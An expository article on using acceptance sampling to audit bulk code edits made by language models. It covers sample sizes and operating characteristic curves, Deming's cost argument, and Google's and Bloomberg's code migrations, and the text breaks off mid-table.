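# Statistical sampling audits of bulk code edits made by language models

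## Bulk edits by language models and the idea of acceptance sampling

Acceptance sampling is a method of quality control in which an inspector examines a random sample from a batch of goods and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on that sample. Factories have used it since the 1920s. A large language model, a program that writes text and code on request, can now make the same sort of change at thousands of places in a codebase in one campaign, and a software team must then decide whether to merge that batch into the code its organisation runs. Reading every change may cost more than making the changes did. Reading fifty chosen at random costs little, and how much the team can conclude about the whole batch from those fifty is largely a matter of probability.

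### One change at a thousand places

Suppose a company's programs identify each customer account by a 32-bit signed integer, which can go no higher than 2,147,483,647. The company expects to pass that limit, so it widens the identifier to 64 bits. A function named `getId` now returns the wider type, and 1,000 places in the code call it. At most of these places, a line of Java such as `int id = account.getId();` has to become `long id = account.getId();`. Some need more work because the caller writes the identifier into a file format with room for only four bytes, or passes it to another function that still expects an `int`. Updating all these places is a bulk edit, which makes the same kind of change at many places in a codebase. Each of the 1,000 places is called a site.

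The older tool for this job is a codemod, a program that rewrites code by a fixed rule and gives the same output for the same input. In *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026) explain that such a rule usually has a matching pattern, which finds the lines to change and has placeholders for the names in them, and a rewriting pattern, which puts those names into the new code. Their example replaces an explicit check for a missing value with Java's `Optional` construct, a small change that a large project may need hundreds or thousands of times. For the account identifiers, the rule might change a local variable's type from `int` to `long` wherever the variable receives the result of `getId`.

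When a bulk edit follows a written rule, a reviewer can read the rule, work out which lines it will match, test it on awkward cases and approve it. The reviewer may still approve a faulty rule, since it can match lines its author didn't anticipate. But a mistake in the rule recurs wherever the same pattern occurs, and fixing the rule corrects it everywhere.

When a language model writes each edit separately, a reviewer can't verify the edits by checking the prompt, because the prompt only states the intended change. Suppose engineers need to widen an account identifier at 1,000 sites in the code. For each site, they send the model a prompt asking for the change, along with the surrounding code, and the model writes an edit. One edit may be correct while another contains `int id = (int) account.getId();`, which compiles and passes every test that uses small account numbers, but corrupts any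 identifier above the old limit.

Models can also write codemods, so the difference does not come from using a model. *SPELL* (2026) describes a system in which a model helps to produce a reusable migration script instead of many separate edits. At Meta, Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on 16 kinds of Python rewrite in *Don't Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*. Transformation programs written by the model reached a precision of 0.95, against 0.60 when the model rewrote each piece of code itself. Those scores come from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and are a poor guide to current systems. The difference in what a reviewer must read is a better guide. The transformation programs averaged 34.4 lines, while direct rewriting left every output to check.

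Teams still choose separate edits because real code varies too much for general rules. Even with GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tried, Allain and colleagues found that small local edits suit general rules much better than edits that span a function or several statements. *ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Google. A rule-based checker can add a line that reserves memory for a list when one simple loop fills the list, but it fails when several loops, branches or helper functions do the filling, and writing a rule for each variant is often more work than fixing the code by hand. Google's system therefore uses a model to write each change, drawing on a library of prompt recipes. It has landed over 6,400 commits (recorded sets of changes), and more than 99.5% of them never had to be reversed. Human reviewers read those commits before they went in, and a commit is reversed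 only when somebody notices a problem, so the reversal rate doesn't measure how often the model errs.

Other evidence suggests that errors in separately written changes can be common. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) examined 1,455 model-written restructurings of Java code and found signs that 106 of them (7.3%) had broken callers, meaning code elsewhere that relied on the old version. An automatic screen for risky dependencies flagged 93.8% of the candidates, so it did little to help reviewers decide where to look.

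Making the model repeatable would not let reviewers check a rule instead of the edits either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always takes the likeliest next fragment of text. The main cause, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, is that servers process requests in groups of varying size, which changes the order of the arithmetic and so its rounding. Engineers can now remove that variation, so that a model returns the same edit when it gets the same site again, but nobody can deduce from this what it will write at the next site. A codemod is also repeatable, and a person can read the rule it applies at every site.

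### Bell Laboratories and the wartime tables

Acceptance sampling, which judges a batch without inspecting all of it, came out of the American telephone system. Harold Dodge, at AT&T's manufacturing arm, wanted to know how many pieces an inspector needed to examine from each lot of materials, and he developed the first tables with Harry Romig. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) dated the central concepts to 1924 and 1927. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) described a method that was meant to protect the consumer against defective material at a minimum of inspection expense.

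The textbook chapter *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background* recounts that American industry was slow to adopt statistical quality control until war made the armed services a major customer. Dodge and Romig completed sampling tables for Army Ordnance in 1942, and intensive courses taught inspectors to use them. Those tables led to the military standard MIL-STD-105. According to Quality Magazine, the standard first appeared in 1950, was last revised in 1989 and lost its official status in 1995. Civilian standards still use its tables.

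NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* uses bullets to illustrate the wartime need for sampling, because test-firing every bullet would leave none to ship. Reading a code edit does not use it up, so bulk edits are closer to the telephone parts that Dodge and Romig had in mind. Their tables apply to inspections that leave the piece intact. A factory can therefore always inspect every piece, and sampling avoids that expense when the lot does not need full inspection.

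### The terms, applied to code

A lot is the batch of edits that the team accepts or rejects as a whole. Dodge and Romig wanted the pieces in a lot to come from a common source under essentially the same conditions, and they warned against pooling batches that were likely to differ in quality. For a bulk edit, that suggests a lot should contain one kind of change, made with one prompt and one version of the model, so a team that switched models halfway through would have two lots.

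The inspection unit is the item the team draws and judges, which can be an edit, a file, or a pull request (a bundle of edits proposed for merging together). The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last edition of the military standard, leaves this choice open and notes that the unit of inspection need not match the unit of shipment. The choice can change the defect rate, so a rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated. Suppose the 1,000 edits are split into 50 pull requests of 20 edits each, and 20 edits are wrong. The lot is 2% defective if the unit is an edit. If the unit is a pull request, and any wrong edit makes the whole request defective, the rate could be 2%, if all the errors are in one request, or 40%, if each is in a different one.

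A defect is an edit that breaks a stated requirement, whether or not a test fails. The `(int)` edit above is a defect if the code is required to preserve every 64-bit identifier exactly.

A random sample is one selected by chance alone. Dodge and Romig described doing this with numbered chips in a mixing bowl. A software team can number its edits and select from them with a random-number generator. The first fifty files in alphabetical order are not a random sample, nor are fifty edits that a reviewer thinks are typical.

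The acceptance number, c, is the largest number of defects in the sample at which the team still accepts the lot. With c = 0, the team rejects the whole lot if the sample contains a single wrong edit. Any such plan carries a consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad lot, and a producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a good one. Inside one company, the producer may be the team that ran the campaign, and the consumer may be the people who must maintain the code afterwards. Dodge and Romig used the terms the same way for two departments of one factory.

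### Fifty readings out of a thousand

Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of the 1,000 edits are wrong, that a reviewer reads 50 at random, and that c = 0. The first edit she reads is sound with probability 980/1000. If it is, 979 sound edits remain among 999, so the second is sound with probability 979/999, and so on through fifty readings:

P(accept) = 980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 931/951 ≈ 0.355

In more than a third of such audits, the team would see no wrong edit and merge all twenty. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong edit she sees, as Dodge and Romig assumed of their inspectors. If she can miss one, the chance of accepting this lot is higher.

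Repeating the calculation for every possible number of wrong edits gives the operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability that the plan accepts a lot against the lot's true defect rate. For this plan, the probability is 1 for a lot with no wrong edits and drops immediately, to about 0.90 with two wrong edits, 0.77 with five, and 0.60 with ten. The curve flattens after twenty wrong edits, where the probability is 0.355, and reaches 0.07 at fifty and less than 0.005 at a hundred. An ideal plan would accept every lot up to the tolerated defect rate and reject every lot above it, but this requires checking every edit without error.

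How well the plan works depends on which lots the team wants to reject. Dodge and Romig built their tables on a consumer's risk of 0.10. By that standard, a sample of fifty edits with c = 0 is large enough to catch a lot that is 5% defective but much too small to catch one that is 2% defective. The plan is also somewhat too strict for good lots, since it rejects a lot with only two wrong edits about one time in ten.

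Setting c = 0 looks like the strict choice, but it can be the expensive one. For lots of 1,000 pieces, a tolerance of 3% defective and a consumer's risk of 0.10, Dodge and Romig listed several plans that give the same protection. Two of them show the trade, for a factory whose product normally runs at 0.45% defective and which inspects the whole of any lot that fails:

| Pieces in sample | c | Chance that a normal lot fails | Average pieces inspected per lot |
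|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |

The smaller sample leads to more work because it sends so many decent lots to full inspection. Google's identifier migration illustrates, with real numbers, how to calculate the sample size for a given tolerance.

### Three things people want from a sample

A team might read fifty edits from a batch to decide whether to merge it, to learn how reliable the model is, or to catch bugs. Such a sample is much more useful for some of these purposes than for others.

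Acceptance sampling is used to decide what to do with a batch, or lot. Dodge and Romig explicitly said that the number of defects in the sample serves this decision and is not meant to "estimate" the lot's quality, and NIST makes the same point. The statistical literature calls this situation Type A sampling, which SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* describes as sampling where the sample represents a single lot of finite size. Checking fifty edits would lead to a lot with fifty wrong edits being stopped about 93% of the time.

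Measuring the model's reliability means estimating the error rate of the process that made the lot, which is how often this model, with this prompt, goes wrong at sites of this kind, including sites it has not reached yet. A sample of 50 edits gives only a rough estimate. If one edit is defective, the natural estimate is 2%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. A sample with no defects is hardly more informative, because a process with an error rate of 0.5% produces one 78% of the time, and a process with an error rate of 2% still produces one 36% of the time. Comparing two processes takes even more evidence. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues on coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. On a set of 500 tasks, detecting an improvement of two percentage points in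 the success rate took about nine complete runs, and detecting an improvement of one point took about 36.

A small random sample is unlikely to catch any particular bug. A reviewer who reads 50 of 1,000 edits has a 5% chance of reading any given wrong edit, so she can expect to read one of the twenty in the toy lot. To have a 95% chance of reading a given wrong edit, she would have to read 950. Even in the lot with fifty wrong edits, which the plan nearly always rejects, each wrong edit has a 95% chance of going unread.

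An engineer who finds a defect in the sample, such as an `(int)` cast, can search the whole lot for others like it in seconds. The defects found by that search should not be added to the sample count, because they were not selected at random.

Dodge and Romig acknowledged this limit and did not aim to ensure that every piece conformed. They thought that characteristics of vital importance might not be suitable for sampling at all where full inspection was feasible. If one wrong identifier could send a payment to the wrong account, the team probably needs to read every edit that touches payments, however it checks the rest.

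### What to settle before the draw

The probabilities above hold only if the team fixes the plan before anyone looks at an edit.

An audit plan must define in writing what counts as a defect. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows that one defect will cause the whole campaign to be rejected has an incentive to dismiss a doubtful edit as a matter of style. The military standard classifies defects as critical, major or minor by their consequences and allows a separate limit for each class. A code audit can do the same if the classes are defined before the review starts.

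The team also has to freeze the list of edits. The Department of Defense required contractors to identify each lot, keep it intact, and settle its size before drawing any units. Freezing is also necessary because running the language model again may produce different text at the same sites, so a sample from Monday's run is no evidence about edits that the model regenerates on Tuesday. The lot is therefore the exact text of the stored edits, not the prompt used to generate them.

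After a rejection, a team can easily loosen its acceptance rule without meaning to. If a reviewer finds one wrong edit among the fifty and corrects it, and the team merges the rest, the team has in effect moved from c = 0 to c = 1. This raises its chance of accepting the toy lot from 0.355 to 0.736. Drawing a fresh sample after a bad one has much the same effect. With up to three independent draws from the unchanged lot, the chance that at least one contains no wrong edits is about 0.73. Dodge and Romig allowed a second sample in some plans, but they set its size and acceptance number in advance and counted the defects from both samples together.

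They dealt with a rejected lot by inspecting all the remaining pieces and correcting or replacing the defective ones. For the toy lot, this rule requires reading 663 edits on average, because nearly two in three audits end in a full reading. A team that cannot read that many edits can discard the lot, revise the prompt and generate a new lot, which needs its own sample.

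## Google's identifier migration: sizing the sample for a single batch

Google has had to widen identifiers in its advertising code from 32 to 64 bits. The code runs to more than 500 million lines, and dozens of its identifier types, such as those for users, merchants and campaigns, began as 32-bit integers. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa et al., 2025) estimates that the migration affected tens of thousands of places across thousands of files and would have taken hundreds of engineering years by hand. Google had a language model make most of the edits and had people read all the changes. These figures give a realistic scale for calculating how many edits a random sample would need.

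### How Google made and checked the edits

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers carried out 39 of these migrations, one for each identifier, over twelve months. Every night their system searched Google's code index for references to the identifier, then for references to those references, up to five steps away. It sorted the places it found by whether they seemed to need changing and passed whole files, with the suspect lines marked, to an internal version of Google's Gemini model. The system made three attempts at each file and picked one at random from those that succeeded.

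Each attempt had to pass six checks, ordered from the least to the most resource-intensive. The system discarded an attempt if the model had returned no usable answer, had changed only white space, or had produced a file that a parser could not read or found identical in structure to the old one. It then showed the model both versions and asked whether the change had been necessary. Finally, it built the code and ran the regression tests. A developer reviewed every change that survived, and the owners of the code had to accept it before it went in. In all, 306 reviewers from 149 teams took part. A sampling audit of these changes is therefore hypothetical, since Google inspected all of them.

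These checks stop any edit that breaks the build before it reaches a reviewer, so the defects left for a human to find are in code that still builds. Ziftci and colleagues give a toy example in which a function reads the top bit of an identifier by shifting it 31 places. Once the identifier has 64 bits, the shift has to be 63. Because the function already accepts a 64-bit value, the compiler will not report an error if an edit updates the surrounding types but leaves the 31 unchanged.

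A sample of edits also cannot include places that the search missed. The search did not list references more than five steps away, and Google relied on regression tests and, for its two largest identifiers, slow roll-outs to expose any harm. To find out whether necessary changes are missing, a team has to sample the unedited code too.

The work produced 595 code changes, the bundles that Google's engineers submit for review. The model wrote 214 entirely, developers altered another 229 after the model started them, and developers wrote the remaining 152 by hand. Ziftci and colleagues also report 93,574 "edits", of which the model made 64,996, or 69.46%. They count edits by Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of one-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Replacing `int` with `long` therefore counts as several edits, so the number of sites must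 have been far smaller than 93,574.

The calculations below assume a hypothetical lot of 65,000 model-written edits, each at its own site. The number is Google's, but the unit is different. The lot is also more uniform than Google's would have been. In Google's migration, two of the 39 identifiers accounted for half of all the characters changed, and the model handled Java, C++ and Python well but Dart, another programming language, poorly. Dodge and Romig's warning against pooling batches of different quality would therefore apply to the real campaign.

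### A changed edit is not the same as a wrong one

A rough estimate of how often the model errs helps in planning a sample. Nikolov and colleagues describe another Google migration, in which the model converted old test files from version 3 to version 4 of JUnit, a library for testing Java code. The migration covered 5,359 files and more than 149,000 lines in three months, and about 87% of the code the model generated was committed unchanged. There are good reasons not to treat the other 13% as the model's error rate.

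Nikolov and colleagues report that engineers in the identifier migration usually had to undo at least some of the model's changes because they were "either incorrect or not necessary". An unnecessary change may be harmless. Ziftci and colleagues show cases where the model only reformatted a line or added a comment naming the value beside it. A developer who removes such a comment improves the code but doesn't correct a defect, unless the requirements forbid stray comments.

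The human share also includes jobs that the model never did. Developers manually handled some files that exceeded the model's input limit, which later versions of Gemini have eased. They also handled tests that compared their output with stored files only a special tool could update, and tests that were already failing before the migration. The model's 64,996 characters include some that developers later removed, because the paper compares the original file with the model's version and, separately, the model's version with the final one.

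The opposite error, in which a reviewer approves a wrong edit unchanged, is more dangerous. JUnit 3 runs a method as a test if its name begins with "test", but JUnit 4 requires an `@Test` marker. If a conversion omits the marker from one method, JUnit 4 skips that method and runs the others in the file, so the suite still passes with one fewer test. If the reviewer overlooks the omission, the edit counts towards the 87%.

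Suppose reviewers change 130 of 1,000 edits, 30 of which were wrong, and miss another 10 wrong edits. The rate of change is 13%, the model's defect rate is 4%, and the defect rate of the merged code is 1%. The same 13% rate of change could occur with almost any defect rate, depending on how many of the changed and unchanged edits were wrong. Auditors therefore need to judge each sampled edit themselves, against the requirement that the team wrote down beforehand.

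Google's other published percentages don't give a defect rate. Nikolov and Taneja (2024), in *Accelerating code migrations with AI*, report that over 75% of the characters the model generated ended up in the codebase, and that the model predicted with 91% accuracy whether a Java file needed an edit. A model can pick the right file and still edit it wrongly. Nikolov and colleagues write that manual review currently assures quality and that the long-term effect on quality remains to be seen. A team planning an audit of a similar lot should treat the defect rate, p, as unknown.

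### Deriving the sample size

The simplest plan accepts the lot only if the sample contains no defects. To size the sample, the team chooses a defect rate too high to merge and the risk it will accept of merging a lot with that rate by bad luck. Teams usually set this risk at 5%, which is called 95% confidence.

Let the lot hold N edits, of which D are wrong, and let the team read n of them. The chance of seeing no wrong edit is the number of possible samples made up entirely of sound edits, divided by the number of all possible samples:

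P(no defects) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula is the zero-defect case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. It is a shorter way to write the product of fractions that gave 0.355 for the lot of 1,000.

In a large lot the fractions barely change. If 650 of the 65,000 edits are wrong, the first edit is sound with probability 0.99. After 298 sound edits, the next one is sound with probability 64,052/64,702, or 0.98995. Treating every draw as having the same probability, 1 − p, gives the binomial version:

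P(no defects) ≈ (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, that is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, which the team rounds up to 299. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and 2.9957 is nearly 3, so a reviewer can estimate the sample size mentally as 3/p.

| Defect rate to rule out | Wrong edits in a lot of 65,000 | n from the formula | 3/p | Exact n for this lot |
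|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,500 | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| 5% | 3,250 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| 1% | 650 | 299 | 300 | 298 |
| 0.1% | 65 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 2,927 |

A sample of 29 edits is enough to stop a run in which one edit in ten is wrong. Detecting a defect rate ten times lower requires reading about ten times as many edits. Cutting the risk of accepting a bad batch tenfold only about doubles the reading. For a 1% defect rate, Dodge and Romig's consumer's risk of 10% requires a sample of 230 edits, and a risk of 1% requires 459.

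The same arithmetic works in reverse for a team that has already read some edits. Surgeons know it as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular adverse event among their patients. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. If a team reads 300 edits and finds no defects, the result is still compatible with a defect rate of 1%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) restate the rule by saying that after no events among n patients, three events among the next n would be quite possible, so a reviewer who has read 300 sound edits should not be surprised to find three wrong ones in the next 300.

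The 95% is the probability that the audit rejects a lot that is 1% defective, not the probability that an accepted lot is good. If every campaign a team ran were 1% defective, about one audit in twenty would still pass, and every lot that passed would be 1% defective. The probability that an accepted lot is good also depends on how often the team produces good lots, which the sample alone doesn't show.

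### When the size of the lot matters

People often expect a sample to be some percentage of the batch. For a fixed defect rate, the required number hardly depends on the batch at all. To rule out a 1% defect rate with 95% confidence and c = 0, a team has to read:

| Edits in the lot | Wrong edits at 1% | Edits to read |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 65,000 | 650 | 298 |
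| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

For the same precision, a large batch of edits needs a sample about as big as a small batch does, provided that the edits are selected at random.

The size of the lot starts to matter when there are few wrong edits. If one edit among 65,000 is wrong, the team must read 95% of the lot, or 61,750 edits, to have a 95% chance of including it in the sample. The binomial formula fails badly here, giving a sample size of nearly 195,000, three times the number of edits that exist. With ten wrong edits, the correct sample size is still about 16,800. In practice, a standard such as "no more than a handful of defects anywhere" requires the team to inspect the full lot.

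If a team had treated Google's 5,359 JUnit files as one lot and sampled it by file, it could have ruled out 54 defective files, or 1%, by reading 288. The identifier migration contained only 443 code changes that the model had written or started. If the team had sampled those by code change, it would have had to read 233, more than half, to rule out four defective ones.

Splitting a campaign therefore requires much more reading. If the hypothetical 65,000 edits were divided into ten lots of 6,500, each with its own decision at the same standard, each lot would need 292 readings, and the total would rise from 298 to 2,920. The extra reading would provide a separate guarantee for each lot. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the lots are likely to differ.

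### Allowing for a few defects

With c = 0, 299 edits is the smallest sample that rejects a 1% defective lot at least 95% of the time. This plan also rejects some good lots. If only 65 of the 65,000 edits are wrong, a rate of 0.1%, the sample still contains at least one of them 26% of the time, and the lot fails.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes a plan as a compromise between two points on the operating characteristic curve: a good quality level that should nearly always pass and a bad one that should nearly always fail. The published tables indexed by acceptance quality limit start from the good level and suit a continuing series of lots. For a single batch, the team can fix the bad level first, then compare how plans with different acceptance numbers perform at the good level. By the binomial formula, every plan below accepts a 1% defective lot just under 5% of the time. The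 last two columns are calculated for a true defect rate of 0.1%, with the team reading the whole lot after a failed audit.

| c | Edits in sample | Chance that the 0.1% lot fails | Average edits read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 25.9% | 17,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 8.2% | 5,800 |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% | 2,300 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% | 1,300 |

In Dodge and Romig's table for lots of 1,000, a larger sample also reduced the average amount of inspection, but the saving is much greater in a large lot because a failed audit now means reading more than 64,000 edits. Reading 474 more edits at the start, and allowing up to three wrong edits in the sample (c = 3) instead of none (c = 0), saves nearly 16,000 readings on average. The team still corrects any wrong edits it finds in an accepted sample.

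Levinson (2018), in *When and How to Use Zero Acceptance Number Sampling*, holds that zero-defect plans are viable when suppliers are confident in their quality. Consistent with this, a lot with a defect rate of 0.01% fails the 299-edit audit only 3% of the time. ASTM, the American standards organisation, sets a similar condition for replacing full screening with sampling, since the savings appear only if the submitted product is good enough to pass. A team running a new prompt for the first time has no basis for that confidence, so c = 0 is a poor default for it.

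More elaborate plans can reduce the sample further. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* lists double plans, which take a second sample when the first is inconclusive, and sequential plans, which decide after each item whether to stop. They help most when inspecting the sample is most of the work. In this lot, an unnecessary rejection would create more work than the inspection, and a somewhat larger single sample is a simpler way to make one less likely.

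### What is left after a failed lot has been read in full

If the team corrects every defect in a failed lot, as Dodge and Romig prescribed, that lot ends up clean, and the only defects left in the codebase come from lots that passed. The average outgoing quality is the long-run defect rate after all this. NIST gives it as:

AOQ = Pₐ × p × (N − n) / N

Pₐ is the probability that the lot passes. The last factor is there because only the unread edits of an accepted lot can still hold defects. For the plan with n = 299 and c = 0, a lot of 65,000 gives these results:

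| Defect rate before the audit | Wrong edits before | Chance of passing | Wrong edits left, on average | Edits read, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 65 | 74.1% | 48 | 17,000 |
| 0.33% | 217 | 36.8% | 79 | 41,200 |
| 1% | 650 | 5.0% | 32 | 61,800 |

On average, the most wrong edits remain after the audit when a lot's defect rate is moderate, because very good lots contain few wrong edits and very bad ones nearly always fail and get a full reading. The average outgoing defect rate peaks at about 0.12%, or some 80 wrong edits, when one edit in 300 is wrong before the audit. Quality engineers call this peak the average outgoing quality limit. It is attractive to quote because it holds whatever the model's defect rate is.

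This figure is an average over many lots, though. A lot that starts with 217 wrong edits either passes with all 217 still in place or fails and ends with none. The mean of those two outcomes can be useful for a factory that ships lots every day, but a company that widens its identifiers once gets only one of them.

The limit also depends on the team carrying out the full reading and on the readers recognising every defect. If they miss some, defects remain even in the lots they read in full, so the true limit is higher. The team may also not have enough reviewers' time for a full reading. In the JUnit migration, according to Nikolov and colleagues, the speed at which engineers could review changes was the bottleneck, and the team deliberately limited how many it generated each week. At a hypothetical two minutes per edit, a failed audit of this lot would require more than 2,100 hours of reading.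 The 0.12% limit doesn't apply to a team that knows it will never spend those hours.

### Deming's objection: read everything or nothing

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose teaching shaped quality control in Japanese industry after 1950, thought most acceptance sampling was a waste of money. He argued that if each inspection costs the same and each defect does the same damage, the cheapest policy is to inspect every item or none.

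SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets into it. If a part is defective with probability p, inspecting it costs k₁ and saves p × k₂ on average, so inspection saves money when p exceeds k₁/k₂. The cost of a replacement part is the same with or without inspection, so it cancels out. If inspection saves money on one part, it does so on every part, since nothing distinguishes them. Inspecting half the lot therefore costs something between inspecting all of it and inspecting none.

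In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and a repair $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. The actual rate was 0.015%, so the company lost almost 30 cents on each circuit it tested, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best to check every transaction.

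For the hypothetical lot of 65,000 edits, suppose that reading one costs $2 and that a wrong edit, once merged, costs $400 on average to trace and repair. Reading the whole lot costs $130,000, which equals the repair cost of merging it unread if the defect rate is 2/400, or 0.5%. If the rate is 0.2%, merging the lot unread costs 130 × $400 = $52,000 and the team should read nothing, whereas at 1% it costs $260,000 and the team should read everything.

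The conclusion can also apply to production lines with several inspection stages. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, a paper in *Management Science*, shows that, under certain conditions, the best plan inspects either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. Google's least demanding checks follow that pattern. Running a parser or a build takes so few resources per file that the system checks every file this way.

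The $400 is the weakest number in the calculation. Deming's rule assumes that someone tests the finished product before it leaves, and that a defective part always makes the product fail. A wrong shift of 31 places may pass every test and surface months later in another team's data. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the formula's logic but objects that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to assess. The damage grows as a defect travels further downstream, and much of it is to reputation. If the true figure were $4,000, the break-even rate would fall to 0.05%, and the team in the example should read everything at either defect rate.

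### Learning the defect rate first

The more basic objection to Deming's rule is that it assumes p is known. SPC for Excel says that p should come from a control chart, a running record of the defect rate with limits that show when a process has changed, and that even a policy of no inspection requires enough checking to maintain the chart. Papadakis, who examined several manufacturing cases in 1985, likewise lists among the critical assumptions that the process is monitored continuously and that no batch was made while it was out of control. Deming himself wrote in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that a manufacturer whose processes are not in statistical control "can make no rational prediction about his product and costs".

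A team with one new campaign has no chart, an untested prompt and 65,000 edits of unknown quality, so it doesn't know which of Deming's two policies is cheaper. It can use a random sample to find out. In the example, the team could read 1,000 edits for $2,000, merge the rest if it finds four defects or fewer, and otherwise read everything. If the true defect rate is 0.2%, the team would read everything unnecessarily about 5% of the time, wasting roughly $78,000 each time. If the rate is 1%, it would wrongly merge the rest about 3% of the time, losing about $130,000 each time. The expected loss from a wrong decision is around $4,000 in either case, which is small compared with the cost of guessing. When the true rate is close to 0.5%, wrong decisions are common but do little harm, because the two policies cost nearly the same.

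Under Deming's argument, sampling is therefore still useful for choosing between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing, but not when the defect rate p is already well known. Baudin gives the example of a car-parts supplier with three defective parts in its last million. A new delivery of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects before inspection, and inspecting 260 parts raises that to 99.7%. He recommends cheap automatic gauges on every part instead. The closest equivalent for code is a mechanical check on every edit, and Nikolov and colleagues note that a parser can easily detect simple faults such as needless comments or changes to methods that the model should have left alone.

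A team applying Deming's rule should not use the rule of three to estimate the defect rate. Expected cost depends on the expected defect rate, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit, which is close to the worst rate the data allow. If the team reads 299 edits and finds no defects, the upper limit is 1%. That is above the break-even rate of 0.5%, so a cautious manager who treats it as the estimate might order a full reading unnecessarily. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% upper bounds, chosen to be conservative, may backfire in this kind of calculation.

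Laplace's rule of succession, which Baudin uses for a supplier's deliveries, gives a more suitable figure. It initially treats every possible defect rate as equally likely and estimates the chance that the next item is defective as (defects + 1)/(items + 2). After 299 clean readings, that is 1/301, or 0.33%, and the team should merge. The starting assumption matters when no defects have been found. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and yields 0.17%. With a break-even rate of 0.25%, the two estimates would lead to opposite policies. The paper on zero numerators gives this kind of conflict as a reason to include real prior information in the calculation.

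For a model's edits, that information would have to come from earlier campaigns, and it would be relevant only if the process had stayed the same. Google's process stayed nearly the same, because Ziftci and colleagues used one fixed version of the model throughout the study. But their published records count changed characters. If the developers had also recorded whether each edit they undid was wrong or merely unnecessary, and had checked a random sample of the edits they left alone, they could have started a fortieth migration with an estimate of p.

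Reviewers may have to keep reading the edits even after they have a good estimate of the defect rate. Deming insisted that acceptance sampling does not improve a product's quality, and that a steady defect rate falls only when management changes the system that produces the defects. For a bulk edit, the system is the model, the prompt, the code shown to the model and the automatic checks. When Google's engineers found themselves undoing many of the model's changes, they invested in more automatic verification. Changing the system doesn't always work. In several of the factories that Papadakis studied, the defect rate stayed above break-even for years, and inspectors kept checking every piece.

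## Bloomberg's two migrations: dividing the sample by code context

In the first half of 2026, Bloomberg, the financial data company, used a language model to help with two very different migrations. One moved C++ projects from an in-house build system to CMake, a widely used public one. The other repackaged Python programs so that each declares and carries the libraries it needs. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) count 2,039 pull requests from the C++ migration and 294 from the Python one.

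A simple random sample of all 2,333 changes would be mostly C++, even though the Python changes had passed weaker checks. An auditor can avoid this by dividing the changes into groups, then sampling each group separately. Statisticians call the groups strata and the method stratified sampling.

### What the model did in each campaign

Bloomberg's old C++ build files follow a strict format, so the model never had to write the new files itself. It extracted the sources, libraries and compiler settings from each old file into a structured record, which fixed templates turned into CMake files. Before opening a pull request, the pipeline checked that the record had the required form, built the project and ran its unit tests.

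The model itself migrated the Python programs, which ranged from single scripts to repositories that mix Python with C++. Bloomberg sorted the 1,880 Python tasks into 18 categories. Three of these, covering 337 tasks, had their own prompts of 500 to 600 lines, and the other 15 shared a generic prompt. The pipeline then applied seven rules based on past mistakes, packaged the program, and compared the output of its `--help` option before and after the change.

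None of those checks shows whether the program works in production. A Python program that imports `PIL`, for example, needs a package named `pillow`. If the migration declares the wrong package, the program still builds and passes the checks, then fails when the owning team runs it.

### Merge rates record what owners decided

Corchero and colleagues recorded the outcome of every pull request on 30 June, at least two months after the pipeline had opened it.

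| | C++ build | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
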